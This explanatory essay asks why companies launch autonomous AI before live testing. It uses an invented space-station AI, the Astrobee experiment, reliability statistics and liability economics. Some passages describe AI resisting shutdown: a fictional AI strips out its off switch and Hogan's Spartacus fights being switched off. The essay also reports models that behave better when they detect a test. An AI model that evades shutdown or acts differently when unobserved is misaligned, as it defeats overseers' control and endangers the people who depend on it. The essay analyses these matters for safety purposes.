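# Why companies deploy autonomous AI before testing it live: commercial incentives in high-stakes settings

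## What is live testing, and why take a space-station AI as the example?

Live testing means trying a system in its real environment, under limits and supervision, before anyone relies on it. Test pilots do this when they fly a new aircraft without passengers, and railways do it when they run new signalling at night on an empty line. Live testing matters a great deal for autonomous systems, which choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one. It matters most in high-stakes settings, where a single failure can kill people or cause irreversible loss.

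Live testing delays the launch of an autonomous system, and the company earns nothing from the system until it enters service. The company's delay cost is the money it loses for each month it postpones the launch. Testing also lowers the residual risk, which is the chance of a disaster that remains at launch. A company that weighs the two may launch before it has finished testing under real conditions, or before it has begun. Critics have accused Boeing, driverless car operators and AI laboratories of doing this.

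A company may never pay for part of the harm a disaster causes. Under limited liability, the company and its owners can lose no more than they have put in, however large the harm. Harm to people other than those who made the decision is an externality. Rivals can also give a company a reason to hurry that is unrelated to monthly revenue. Economists call it pre-emption when a company moves early to take a prize before a rival does.

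### From simulation to unsupervised service

Engineers can move an AI toward unsupervised service in steps, and each step can expose faults that the previous one could not. One example is an AI meant to run a space station's air, electricity and docking port.

Engineers start with simulation because it is cheap and puts no one at risk. They can run ten thousand dockings overnight, with a thruster failing at the worst moment in each, and replay the same emergency after each software change. This exposes logic errors, such as a power-saving rule that switches off the cabin fans. But a simulator contains only what its builders thought of. If they modelled a carbon dioxide sensor as accurate and the real one drifts after a year in use, the AI will look competent in every run.

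A ground rig replaces parts of the model with real equipment, such as the flight computer, pumps and valves, and a docking mechanism on a test stand. Processors can then run late, connectors can work loose, and two sensors can give different readings for the same pipe. The rig cannot reproduce conditions in orbit. In free fall, warm air doesn't rise and carry a sleeper's breath away as it does on Earth, so carbon dioxide collects around the sleeper's face unless a fan moves it. Engineers who tuned the AI's ventilation rules on a rig would have done so while rising warm air was helping to clear the carbon dioxide.

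In shadow mode, the AI runs on real data from the station, and engineers record its decisions without carrying them out. Human controllers keep running everything. The engineers then compare the AI's decisions with the controllers' and work out whether each difference arose because the AI was wrong, the controllers were wrong, or the station has a quirk that no model included. The test adds no risk for the crew, and it covers ordinary conditions aboard, such as mislabelled cargo or a towel hung over a vent. Its weakness is that the AI's decisions have no consequences. Suppose that at noon the AI would have shut a coolant valve that the controllers left open. All the data after noon come from a station with the valve open, so engineers can't tell from them where the AI's choice would have led, or whether its next ten choices would have corrected any error or made it worse.

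Supervised operation supplies those consequences, because the system acts while a person watches and can take over. One error can now lead to another, and the crew's habits change as they get used to the machine. Engineers need to know about both. But when the supervisor steps in, nobody learns whether the AI would have recovered alone. Watching a system that nearly always works is also dull, so without any sign in the log, a supervisor may be paying much less attention in the tenth month than in the first.

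The operator can find out how the system performs without anyone to catch its errors only by running it unsupervised, and by then people depend on it. A staged rollout makes the final move to unsupervised service smaller. The operator widens the system's scope as evidence of safety accumulates, perhaps starting with lighting and spare power, then adding the docking of uncrewed cargo craft, and finally the air supply. For each stage, the operator can prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case covers only that use, so one for cargo docking does not support giving the system control of the air supply.

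Live testing in this sense starts with shadow mode, the most strictly limited stage, in which the AI takes no action at all. It continues through supervised operation and includes the early stages of a rollout as long as someone is still watching and a fallback exists. Simulation and ground-rig tests come before live testing, so a company that launches after simulation alone has skipped both the rig and all the testing it could have done aboard the station.

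### The station company

The station company and its figures are invented. The company owns one commercial space station with people living aboard, and it has built an AI to run life support, power and docking. "Unsupervised" here means that no controller stands ready to take over. The station still has a crew, who depend on the AI for breathable air.

Unsupervised service would bring the company $20 million a month. Until then the AI brings in nothing, and the example treats a month of revenue lost to testing as lost for good, so the delay cost is $20 million a month. The company's engineers put the chance of a disaster at 20% if it launches after simulation alone. That figure covers the whole of the system's time in service. Live testing lowers it at a continuous rate of 0.1 per month, so that after *t* months the residual risk is

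p(t) = 0.20 × e^(−0.1t)

With a continuous rate of 0.1, the remaining risk is always shrinking at one tenth of its current size per month. One month of testing lowers it from 20% to about 18.1%. It halves roughly every seven months and never reaches zero.

| Months of live testing | Residual risk at launch | Revenue given up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | $0 |
| 6 | 11.0% | $120M |
| 12 | 6.0% | $240M |
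| 24 | 1.8% | $480M |
| 36 | 0.5% | $720M |

Each half-year of testing costs $120 million. The first lowers the risk by nine percentage points, but the last one in the table, from month 30 to month 36, lowers it by less than half a point.

In the example, losing the station would cause $10 billion of harm, but the company can lose at most $2 billion, which is everything its owners have invested. The other $8 billion is an externality that would fall on the families of the people aboard, customers with equipment in the laboratories, operators of other spacecraft who would have to steer around the wreckage, and perhaps a government that had to deal with what was left. Working out which launch date the company would choose takes a separate calculation.

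A space station makes the choice unusually stark. The people aboard cannot step outside if the air goes bad. The company has only one station, so it cannot try the AI on a hundred copies and accept the loss of one, as a maker of delivery robots might. No laboratory on the ground offers months of free fall, so even the best test rig differs greatly from the station. These features also make the station an unusual case. Car companies gather evidence from whole fleets, and an AI laboratory can take a faulty model offline within hours, although that does not undo what the model has already done.

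The example uses a 20% chance of losing everyone aboard, far more than an aviation regulator would tolerate, to make the arithmetic easy to follow. It also assumes, for simplicity, that the system improves at a steady rate. Real test programmes tend to find common faults early and rare ones late, if at all, and one bad test can raise the estimated risk. The engineers' 20% could be badly wrong, because they estimated it before anyone had tried the system aboard, when they knew least about it.

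### Three stories about the same choice

Several fictional companies resemble the station company. In *Tacoma*, a video game that the studio Fullbright released in 2017, a law keeps a company from revenue it wants. In the game's 2088, the Venturis Corporation runs a cargo station between the Earth and the Moon with an AI named ODIN and six human contractors. The contractors are there because the Human Oversight Accord requires a crew on every AI-operated station. According to the essay on the game in the blog series *A Political History of the Future*, unions won that rule after corporations proposed removing people from their stations altogether. Venturis wants to put a string of automated holiday units into orbit, which can be profitable only without a crew to oversee them.

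Venturis orders ODIN to vent the station's oxygen, intending to pass the deaths off as human error and so get the accord repealed. It does not try to earn an exemption by showing that its AI is safe. ODIN helps the crew to escape. The technology never malfunctions, so *Tacoma* illustrates the commercial value of removing supervision, but we can learn little from it about whether the AI was ready to work without it. *A Political History of the Future* complicates the picture of a greedy company and its victims by pointing out that the station's botanist has put most of his savings into one of the holiday units. He therefore stands to gain from the repeal of the law that keeps him in work.

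In the opening story of *Bayeswatch*, a 2021 series, a company called Goldberg Aerospace has an AI that designs spacecraft. The series' writer looks back on it in *bayeswatch a retrospective* (2026), on the discussion forum LessWrong. Nobody at Goldberg means any harm. The company has registered the AI, isolated it from the outside world and followed the standard safety protocols. The only failures so far came when people misread the designs, so the engineers took people out of the process and sent the designs straight to an automated factory.

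The company's third ship is already climbing when a visiting inspector realises that its next stage will be propelled by exploding atomic bombs. Goldberg's engineers find the bombs in the schematic, which none of them had checked before the launch. They had also set the AI's penalty for environmental damage to switch off once a ship reached escape velocity, because they reasoned that there is no environment in space to damage. The shutdown command does nothing, because the AI optimised only for physics and engineering and had removed the shutdown switch as a part that stops the ship from working. With seven minutes left until the nuclear stage, the engineers reprogram a giant laser meant for pushing a probe, and it burns up the ship just as the rocket prepares to drop its payload. It is plausible that a company would drop human review as this one did, since review had produced nothing but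 errors and removing it looked like an improvement in quality as well as speed.

James P. Hogan's novel *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979) is about testing an AI before deploying it. A computer network already runs much of civilisation, and people want to upgrade it with a far more capable AI. Then an accident happens on the Moon. According to the blog post *I've Got Friends in High Places* (sabian30, 2017), engineers ask the existing system to remove a ridge, and it does so with a lunar cannon while they are still on the site. The scientist Raymond Dyer proposes trying the new AI somewhere isolated before the Earth depends on it. According to reader reviews on LibraryThing's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* page, his team installs a version of the AI, named Spartacus, in a space station, gives it an aggressive survival instinct, and provokes it to find out whether people can still switch it off.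 The station, Janus, was not built for the test. In a passage that the publisher Baen has put online, an officer describes it as "formerly intended to be the Icarus C colony and solar station".

Spartacus defends itself far better than the planners expected. Many people die, and the fighting ends only when the computer comes to regard humans as fellow intelligences. The government had hidden an atomic bomb aboard in case all else failed. The test still works, because it shows, a long way from Earth, that Dyer and his colleagues could not count on the off switch, which they had argued about for half the book. It is also a public programme, and Dyer has to persuade the Pentagon and the White House. One LibraryThing reviewer thought a real proposal of this sort would have hit a couple of hundred more roadblocks.

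Stories like these can show how a harm could happen because a reader can check whether each step is plausible. For example, a reader can judge whether a company would attack a rule that stood between it and a large profit, or whether engineers would drop a review step that had only ever caused trouble. If every step is plausible, the harm is possible, and a designer has something to guard against. Stories can't show what share of real launches go wrong, because writers choose the endings, and few players would pay for a game in which the AI passed its trials and worked safely. One LibraryThing reader described this bias in passing, remarking that tales of technology run amok usually have at least one stupid or blindly ambitious character who never considered the consequences, and that Hogan's book was refreshing because its characters did consider them.

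A plot is not even reliable evidence of what its writer believes. According to *bayeswatch a retrospective*, the writer thought in 2021 that the costs of regulating AI still outweighed the benefits and wanted to draw attention to the costs of a slowdown, yet the first *Bayeswatch* story could be read as a plea for more inspectors. The writer also counts the predictions that came true and concedes that the stories missed drones entirely, but scoring a handful of plots after the event does not measure a rate.

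The station company example has the same limitation. We can use its figures to show that launching before the tests are finished would be profitable under certain conditions, but we need the records of real companies to find out whether those conditions are common.

### A real test aboard a station

One team has tried machine learning aboard a real station, and its work is an example of taking the steps in order. On 13 February 2025, researchers used a neural network to help steer Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot 30 centimetres wide that flies around inside the International Space Station by blowing cabin air through twelve nozzles. *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station* (Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone, 2025) describes this as the first use of machine-learning-based control in the station's microgravity.

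The task was motion planning, in which the robot's computer had to find a path from a starting point to a goal, and the forces and turning moments to produce it, with as little effort as possible. Effort here is the sum of uᵀRu over all the time steps, where *u* holds the forces and moments at one step and the matrix *R* sets how heavily each of them counts. The path must obey the laws of motion, stay within limits on speed and thrust, and keep a minimum distance from every obstacle. Rotation and obstacles make the problem non-convex, which means roughly that a computer can keep improving a path until no small change helps and still miss the best one.

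The usual remedy is sequential convex programming. The solver starts with a guess at the whole path, replaces the hard problem with a simpler one that is accurate near that guess, and solves it. It then repeats the process from the improved path until the answer barely changes. The ordinary first guess, called a "cold start", is a straight line. Banerjee and colleagues trained a small network to supply a better one, called a "warm start". They trained it on about 11,000 solved trajectories from a simulation of the station and 2,000 from a simulation of a test table on the ground.

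This division of labour was the first safety measure. The network provides only a starting point, and the conventional solver enforces every constraint on the final path. If the starting point is bad, the solver should need more time, but the robot should still avoid the wall.

After simulation, the team moved to a ground rig at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, where an Astrobee floats on a cushion of air above a flat granite slab inside a mock-up of the station. They spent several day-long sessions there, tuning the software and rehearsing the operation. In Stanford's December 2025 report, *AI advances robot navigation on the International Space Station*, Banerjee compared the robot to a puck on an air-hockey table. It can slide and spin on the slab but cannot rise or tumble.

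Some of the team's difficulties had little to do with the quality of its planner. The load on the robot's processor varied between runs and sessions, so a plan that was ready in time in one run might come too late in another. The researchers had to make the planner's limits adjustable. Astrobee also finds its position by matching camera images against a map of the station, and parts of the Japanese laboratory module, where it flies, have few features to match. The robot could then drift off course even while following a perfect plan. The team chose areas with more features, reduced rotation, and added a routine that aborted the run and let a person steer. A simulation of the planner alone, with perfect knowledge of position and a computer that always kept up, would not have revealed these problems.

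The flight session had tight limits. Astronauts spent 35 minutes setting up and packing away. The robot worked for four hours, while operators on the ground sent it each start and goal and stood ready to take over. Stanford explained that all the obstacles were virtual, so the planner had to treat them as solid but the robot could not hit them. A second Astrobee stayed in its dock as a spare and was not needed.

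The team flew each of 18 trajectories twice, once from a cold start and once from a warm one. They then compared how many iterations, or rounds of calculation, the solver needed before its answer settled.

| Type of movement | Cold start (iterations) | Warm start (iterations) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight movement only | 2,096 | 2,357 | +12% |
| Movement with rotation | 634 | 254 | −60% |
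| Obstacles like those in training | 4,182 | 2,106 | −50% |
| Obstacles unlike those in training | 2,855 | 3,065 | +7% |

The network didn't help with straight movements, because that problem is convex and a straight line is already a good starting guess. With rotation or familiar obstacles, it cut the solver's work by half or more. With unfamiliar obstacles, it no longer saved work. In most of those cases the network's starting path was infeasible, for example because it ran through the obstacle, and the solver needed many rounds to repair it. Average planning time rose from 11.2 seconds to 12.7. Banerjee and colleagues report that cold and warm starts ended in nearly identical paths, but in their own figures for familiar obstacles, the warm-started path's objective value is about a third lower.

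Banerjee told Stanford that the method was "50 to 60% faster, especially in more challenging situations". The paper supports that claim for two of the four categories. The last row is probably the most interesting to a safety engineer, because a system in service will eventually meet something its designers left out of the training data. In that category the network didn't help, and the old solver kept the path safe. The team could find this out at little risk because it had kept the solver in charge. In the example, the station company's AI would control the air and the power directly, with no comparable backup.

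Stanford also presented the result as a sign that the technology is low risk, which goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The test moved the method from level 3 to level 5 on NASA's nine-point scale of technology readiness. Banerjee and colleagues describe level 5 more modestly, as testing in a relevant environment. Eighteen trajectories run in one afternoon can reveal a common fault, but they provide almost no evidence about rare ones.

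Banerjee and a different group of co-authors had published an earlier version of the method in 2020, five years before the method flew. Not all of that time was spent on testing. NASA and the US Office of Naval Research funded the work through grants, so the team had no monthly revenue that depended on the flight date. A five-year delay would cost the station company $1.2 billion in revenue.

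## How much live testing would show that the system is safe?

A test without failures can rule out high failure rates, because a system that failed often would probably have failed during the test, but it cannot prove that the system will never fail. Engineers can calculate which failure rates such a test rules out, and a few months without failures rule out very little.

### What a clean test rules out

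Assume that disasters happen independently of one another, at a constant average rate of *r* per hour. The chance of getting through *T* hours without one is then e^(−rT). An engineer who wants 95% confidence looks for the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−rT) = 0.05, so rT = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/T

A clean run would be even less likely at any higher rate, so after *T* clean hours the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*T*. The 95% describes the method, which would pass a system with a higher rate less than one time in twenty, and is not the probability that this system is safe.

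To show that its AI causes fewer than one disaster in 10,000 hours, the station company would need about 30,000 hours without a disaster. That would take 3.4 years on its only station and, at $20 million a month, cost about $820 million. Six months without a disaster, or roughly 4,400 hours, would rule out only rates above about six disasters a year. An AI that caused a disaster every three months on average would still have a 14% chance of getting through six months without one.

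One disaster in 10,000 hours is also a modest goal, since it allows one every 14 months. The engineers' estimates imply far fewer disasters. If the AI serves for ten years, even the 20% risk after simulation alone means about one disaster in 45 years of operation, and the company would need about 134 clean years to demonstrate that rate. Demonstrating the 6% risk that the engineers expect after a year of live testing would take nearly 500 clean years. Clean hours alone can't support these percentages, so they depend on the engineers' judgement of how many faults the tests will expose and how well the team will repair them.

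A system must also be much safer than the goal requires if it is to have a good chance of passing. An AI that just meets the goal, averaging one disaster per 10,000 hours, has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 hours without one, and an AI ten times safer would still fail about a quarter of the time.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long a system that has worked so far will go on working. They used Bayesian statistics, in which a probability measures the strength of an observer's belief and changes as evidence comes in. For an observer who starts with no view about the failure rate, the chance of *t* more clean hours after *t*₀ clean hours is

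t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When *t* equals *t*₀, the chance is one half, so six clean months give even odds of six more. By the same formula, the chance of staying clean falls to 95% after only ten more days.

An observer with good reasons for confidence can start from a stronger belief, but then the conclusion depends more on that belief than on the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a tester wants to show that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand. The tester essentially has to believe the system has that chance before the test begins.

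### From airliners to driverless cars

Civil aviation has far stricter goals. Littlewood and Strigini cite the usual requirement for airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. At that rate, a single critical system would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft has many critical systems, so they did not think the requirement unreasonable.

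In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli, engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, worked out how long it would take to check a goal of this kind. They calculated how long testers should expect to wait for the first failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours on average before it failed.

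| Copies on test | Expected wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure gives a very imprecise estimate, so a proper test would take even longer. These systems are also so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

Repairing faults found in testing should make the final program better than its test record, but reaching the aviation goal this way could still take far too long. Butler and Finelli used reliability growth models, which predict a program's failure rate from its earlier failures. In one program from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aviation goal after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults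 would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, the estimated time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Testing reveals common faults first, while rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system in which the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

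In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) did similar calculations for driverless cars. The death rate for human drivers in the United States was 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

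| Goal, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than that of human drivers, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate like that of human drivers to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

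The same fleet would need about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. Smaller improvements are harder to distinguish from luck, so demonstrating a 5% improvement in the death rate would take 215 billion miles.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND, Volvo and MobilEye for using the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection seems weak against the figures above. Kalra and Paddock derived the 275 million miles from the binomial distribution. Their figures of 8.8 billion and 11 billion miles do use the bell curve, but they assume nearly 100 deaths, enough for it to be a fair approximation.

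A researcher quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, raises the more basic objection that Kalra and Paddock's calculation treats a car as if observers knew nothing about it except its mileage. Developers always take precautions that give some confidence in a car before its first trip, so the researcher asks how much the driving adds to that confidence. The researcher still values the simple calculation because people keep claiming great safety from far too little evidence.

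By March 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver, according to the newsletter EVwire. That total was approaching RAND's smallest mileage figure for deaths, but Waymo drove those miles while already carrying passengers.

### Why more hours may not be enough

The 3/T calculation works only if the failure rate stays constant and the test resembles service. A software update can change the rate. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair may introduce a new fault, and that nobody can limit how much less reliable this makes the program. To regain confidence, testers have to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. If the station company updates its AI every month and counts only the current version's hours, it never has more than a month of evidence. A month without a disaster rules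 out only rates above 36 a year. The company could argue that a small update leaves most of the old evidence intact, but this is difficult to show for a neural network because retraining can change behaviour far from the fault that engineers meant to repair.

Dangerous conditions may also not occur during a test. If a fire during a docking happens once in ten years on average, there is a 71% chance that none will happen in a 3.4-year test. The company would then launch without knowing how its AI performs in such a fire.

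Testers can accumulate hours faster by running many copies of the system at once. But the copies share the same faults, so a situation that makes one fail will make the others fail too. Running a hundred copies at quiet stations would show testers almost nothing about how the system handles a fire.

Engineers have tried to avoid shared faults by having separate teams write versions of the same program and letting the versions vote on each decision. If three versions each failed once in a million inputs, independently, at least two would fail on the same input only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One explanation, from Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder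 than others, so teams that never speak to each other still make mistakes on the same ones.

In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. Testers would probably see no joint failure in 100 years of testing. If they then assumed that the versions fail independently, they would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

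Aircraft engineers in 1993 did not have to consider whether a system could tell that it was being tested. In 2025 and 2026, AI laboratories and outside researchers found that leading language models could often distinguish tests from real use. Some models wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test, and in some of the experiments, models behaved better when they recognised one. If an AI would override the crew only after concluding that nobody was testing it, 30,000 test hours without a failure would leave its failure rate in service unknown. Training that rewards good behaviour in tests could produce this difference even if the AI had no plan to deceive anyone.

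The measurements come from language models, mostly in conversations and computer tasks, so they do not show how often an AI running a station would behave this way. Shadow mode should reduce the problem because the data are real, but an AI might still notice that its commands have no effect.

### Evidence other than clean hours

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and would need other methods as well. One is fault injection, in which engineers cause a failure on purpose. Suppose a coolant pump on the station fails once every five years. To show with 95% confidence that the AI mishandles fewer than one pump failure in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 trials without an error. That many natural failures would take 15,000 years, but a ground rig that runs 100 trials a day could finish in a month. If the result also holds in orbit, the AI will mishandle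 a pump failure less than once in 5,000 years. The trials cover only that pump, under the conditions the engineers thought to vary. Running them aboard the station would put the crew at risk unless a backup pump was ready.

Near misses are events that could have ended in disaster but did not, such as a carbon dioxide level that rose too far before the AI corrected it. They are more common than disasters, so engineers can measure their rate sooner. Minor crashes can be used in a similar way for driverless cars. Waymo reported in 2026 that its cars had 86% fewer injury crashes in Atlanta than its human benchmark, and that 5.4 million miles were enough to make the result statistically significant. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles in several cities. Neither figure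 establishes Waymo's death rate. A system can avoid common errors and still have a rare fault that kills without any near misses beforehand.

Simulation has improved since the early 1990s. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster and cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. But engineers have to trust the test equipment, including the part that decides whether each answer is correct. They can check a simulator by using it to predict something before they measure it. The station company could predict next month's carbon dioxide levels in each cabin and compare the predictions with the readings. Good agreement would justify some trust in the simulator under ordinary conditions, but not when it simulates a fire that nobody has measured.

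Engineers can use formal proof to show mathematically that a design has a stated property, such as that airlock software never opens both doors at once. A proof can cover every possible sequence of commands, including those no tester would try. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that people and proof software make mistakes, and that a proof applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, which may be wrong. If a faulty sensor reports an open door as closed, the airlock software could open the other door despite the proof.

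Engineers can rarely prove much about a large neural network, but they can prove more about a small, separate program that blocks dangerous commands, much as the conventional solver enforced the safety limits on Astrobee. *Design for Validation* recommends designing a system from the start so that its reliability does not depend directly on quantities that nobody can determine accurately. Littlewood and Strigini cite a similar guideline from Britain's nuclear industry. Assessors never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needs better protection must have a separate safety mechanism.

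A safety case can combine all this evidence, but the combination may be weaker than it looks. Suppose a company has used the same development method *n* times and every product met its goal. Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next product also succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2), for an observer who started with no view of the method. After ten successes out of ten, there is still about an 8% chance that the next product misses its goal. A long test without failures raises confidence further, but in their analysis it doesn't come close to the levels that aviation requires.

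Engineers disagree about how far to rely on such numbers. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. A company that only follows a standard may therefore miss chances to reduce risk.

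In their 2011 paper, Littlewood and Strigini deny having set a single numerical limit for all software. What engineers can establish depends on the system and the available evidence. Littlewood and Strigini still favour stating the uncertainty as a probability, even when there is little reason for confidence before launch. That seems right for the station company, whose directors could otherwise assume a safety case is strong because it is long.

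### When there may be no second try

All of these methods leave some risk at launch, and it matters whether anyone can correct a mistake afterwards. In May 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, published *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence). He argues that some projects allow only one try, because a bad enough failure makes a second impossible.

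Yudkowsky's opening example is Viking 1, a NASA lander that worked on Mars for six years. Engineers could update its software by radio. On 11 November 1982, they sent an update to protect the ageing battery, and it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact. He concludes that being able to send repairs to a distant machine does not make it accessible, because the means of repair can itself break.

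Yudkowsky also uses NASA's Mars Observer to explain why testing on the ground may not be enough. Controllers lost contact with the probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines during the 11-month flight, and exploded when the engine restarted. A vacuum chamber on Earth would not have reproduced months of slow leakage in weightlessness. Yudkowsky thinks such differences rule out any statistical guarantee for a space probe, and he applies the same reasoning to superintelligence. Developers may recover from many small errors, but the whole project is still not recoverable if one large error could kill everyone.

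The examples show that such failures happen, but not how often. Yudkowsky chose missions that ended badly, and he acknowledges that NASA's knowledge brought Mars Observer close to success. Commenters on the essay mostly accepted that there could be a single critical try, but several replied that the real question is how far lessons from testing weaker AI systems still hold for one that could stop people from correcting it. The essay does not measure this. Yudkowsky's defenders answered that he had never denied that experiments teach something, but doubted that they teach enough.

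One commenter suggested that the less an attempt resembles all the earlier attempts put together, the more it counts as a first try. The AI's hundredth docking of an uncrewed cargo craft at the station will be much like the previous 99. But if a fire breaks out soon after the AI takes sole control of the air supply, it will face something it has never handled aboard. Engineers can make that situation more familiar by rehearsing fires on the rig and by first letting the AI control the air under supervision. Unlike Viking, the station also has a crew who could repair an antenna, or run the air supply by hand if the company has kept the manual controls and trained people to use them.

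## Why would a company that fears an accident still launch early?

A company that fears an accident has a reason to test, but each month of testing costs the same and becomes less valuable as the risk falls. At some point, another month costs the company more than it saves. We can calculate when the station company reaches that point, which depends mostly on whose losses its directors count.

### The cheapest launch date

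Suppose the company tests for *t* months. Write R for the delay cost per month, p for the risk before any live testing, k for the rate at which testing lowers the risk, and L for the loss if a disaster happens. Testing costs Rt. The residual risk is p·e^(−kt), and multiplying it by L gives the expected loss from a disaster. The total expected cost is

C(t) = Rt + p·e^(−kt)·L

The first part grows as testing goes on, and the second shrinks. The total is lowest when one more month of testing would save exactly what it costs:

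k·p·e^(−kt)·L = R, which gives t = (1/k) · ln(kpL/R)

If kpL is smaller than R, even the first month costs more than it saves, and the cheapest choice is to skip live testing.

For the station company, R is $20 million, p is 20% and k is 0.1 per month. Suppose its directors count only the $2 billion that the company itself can lose. When live testing begins, the risk is falling by two percentage points a month, which is worth $40 million to the company, twice the cost of a month's delay. After 6.9 months, the risk has fallen to 10% and is falling by only one point a month. That is worth $20 million, which only equals the cost of delay, so the company launches with a 10% chance of disaster.

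Directors who counted the full $10 billion of harm would value each percentage point of accident risk at $100 million. They would test for 23 months and launch with a risk of 2%.

| Months of live testing | Residual risk | Revenue given up | Expected cost to the company | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | $0 | $400M | $2,000M |
| 6.9 | 10.0% | $139M | $339M | $1,139M |
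| 12 | 6.0% | $240M | $360M | $842M |
| 23 | 2.0% | $461M | $501M | $661M |
| 36 | 0.5% | $720M | $731M | $775M |

The first group of directors do fear a disaster, since they give up $139 million to halve the chance of one. But testing for 23 months would cost the company $162 million more than launching at 6.9 months. Even skipping live testing altogether would cost the company less than testing for 23 months. Launching at 6.9 months rather than 23 adds $640 million to the expected harm to other people.

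The residual risk at the cheapest launch date is R/(kL), which does not depend on the initial risk, p. A company that starts with a more dangerous system therefore tests for longer but launches at the same 10% risk.

A company can end up doing less live testing when k is lower, meaning the AI is harder to learn about. Suppose testing lowers the risk at only half the rate. The first month of testing would then save the company $20 million, which is exactly what it costs, so the company would do no live testing. Directors who counted all the harm would test for 32 months instead of 23.

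### Losses that the company never pays

The difference between 6.9 and 23 months comes from the $8 billion externality, which the company doesn't count. A court could normally make the company pay damages for this harm, but limited liability prevents that here.

Lawyers call someone who cannot pay in full for the harm they cause "judgment proof". A person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm has the same financial reason to be careful as someone who might cause $30,000 of harm. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models this effect on safety. The injurer chooses how much care to take, and more care makes an accident less likely. The best level of care for society minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm. An injurer who cannot pay for the full harm counts only the assets they could lose, so they take less care. The launch-date formula is a version of the same calculation,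 with care measured in months of testing.

Under strict liability, an injurer must pay for any harm they cause, however careful they were. Shavell proved that injurers under this rule take no care if their assets are low enough, and more care as their assets rise. The station company's threshold is $1 billion. If it had less than that to lose, the first month of testing would save it less than $20 million, and it would launch straight after simulation.

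Low assets can also lead a company to enter a business it should have stayed out of. In Shavell's example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because its own penalty cannot exceed its assets. If the space station were due to retire in 25 months, with the other figures unchanged, the AI could earn at most $500 million. The company would expect to gain about $160 million by launching after 6.9 months. But once everyone's losses are counted, even the best launch date leaves an expected loss of about $160 million, so the AI should never enter service.

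The negligence rule, under which an injurer who took proper care pays nothing, gives a stronger incentive to take care. According to Shavell, it can make an injurer take full care even when the injurer could not pay for all the harm. But it would not be enough here, even if 23 months of testing counted as proper care and spared the company every cost of a disaster. Those months would still cost $461 million in revenue, compared with $339 million for launching early and accepting the risk. The longer test would become cheaper only if the company had about $3.7 billion at stake.

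The company would also have little reason to insure itself. If it bought insurance for the full $10 billion, four-fifths of the premium would cover harm that others would otherwise bear. Shavell showed that an injurer in this position may rationally buy no insurance, and that one who cares only about average gains and losses will never buy any.

Shavell (2005) said his later model was about individuals, but he expected many, though not all, of its conclusions to hold for firms. Individuals also have consciences. If the directors would give up another $3 billion to avoid killing the crew, L rises to $5 billion, and they test for 16 months and launch with a 4% risk.

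### What if the figures are wrong?

The formula treats p and k as known, but both are the engineers' estimates. Suppose management thinks the engineers were too pessimistic and halves p to 10%. The first month of live testing then seems to save only the $20 million it costs, so management launches without live testing, believing the risk is 10% when it is actually 20%.

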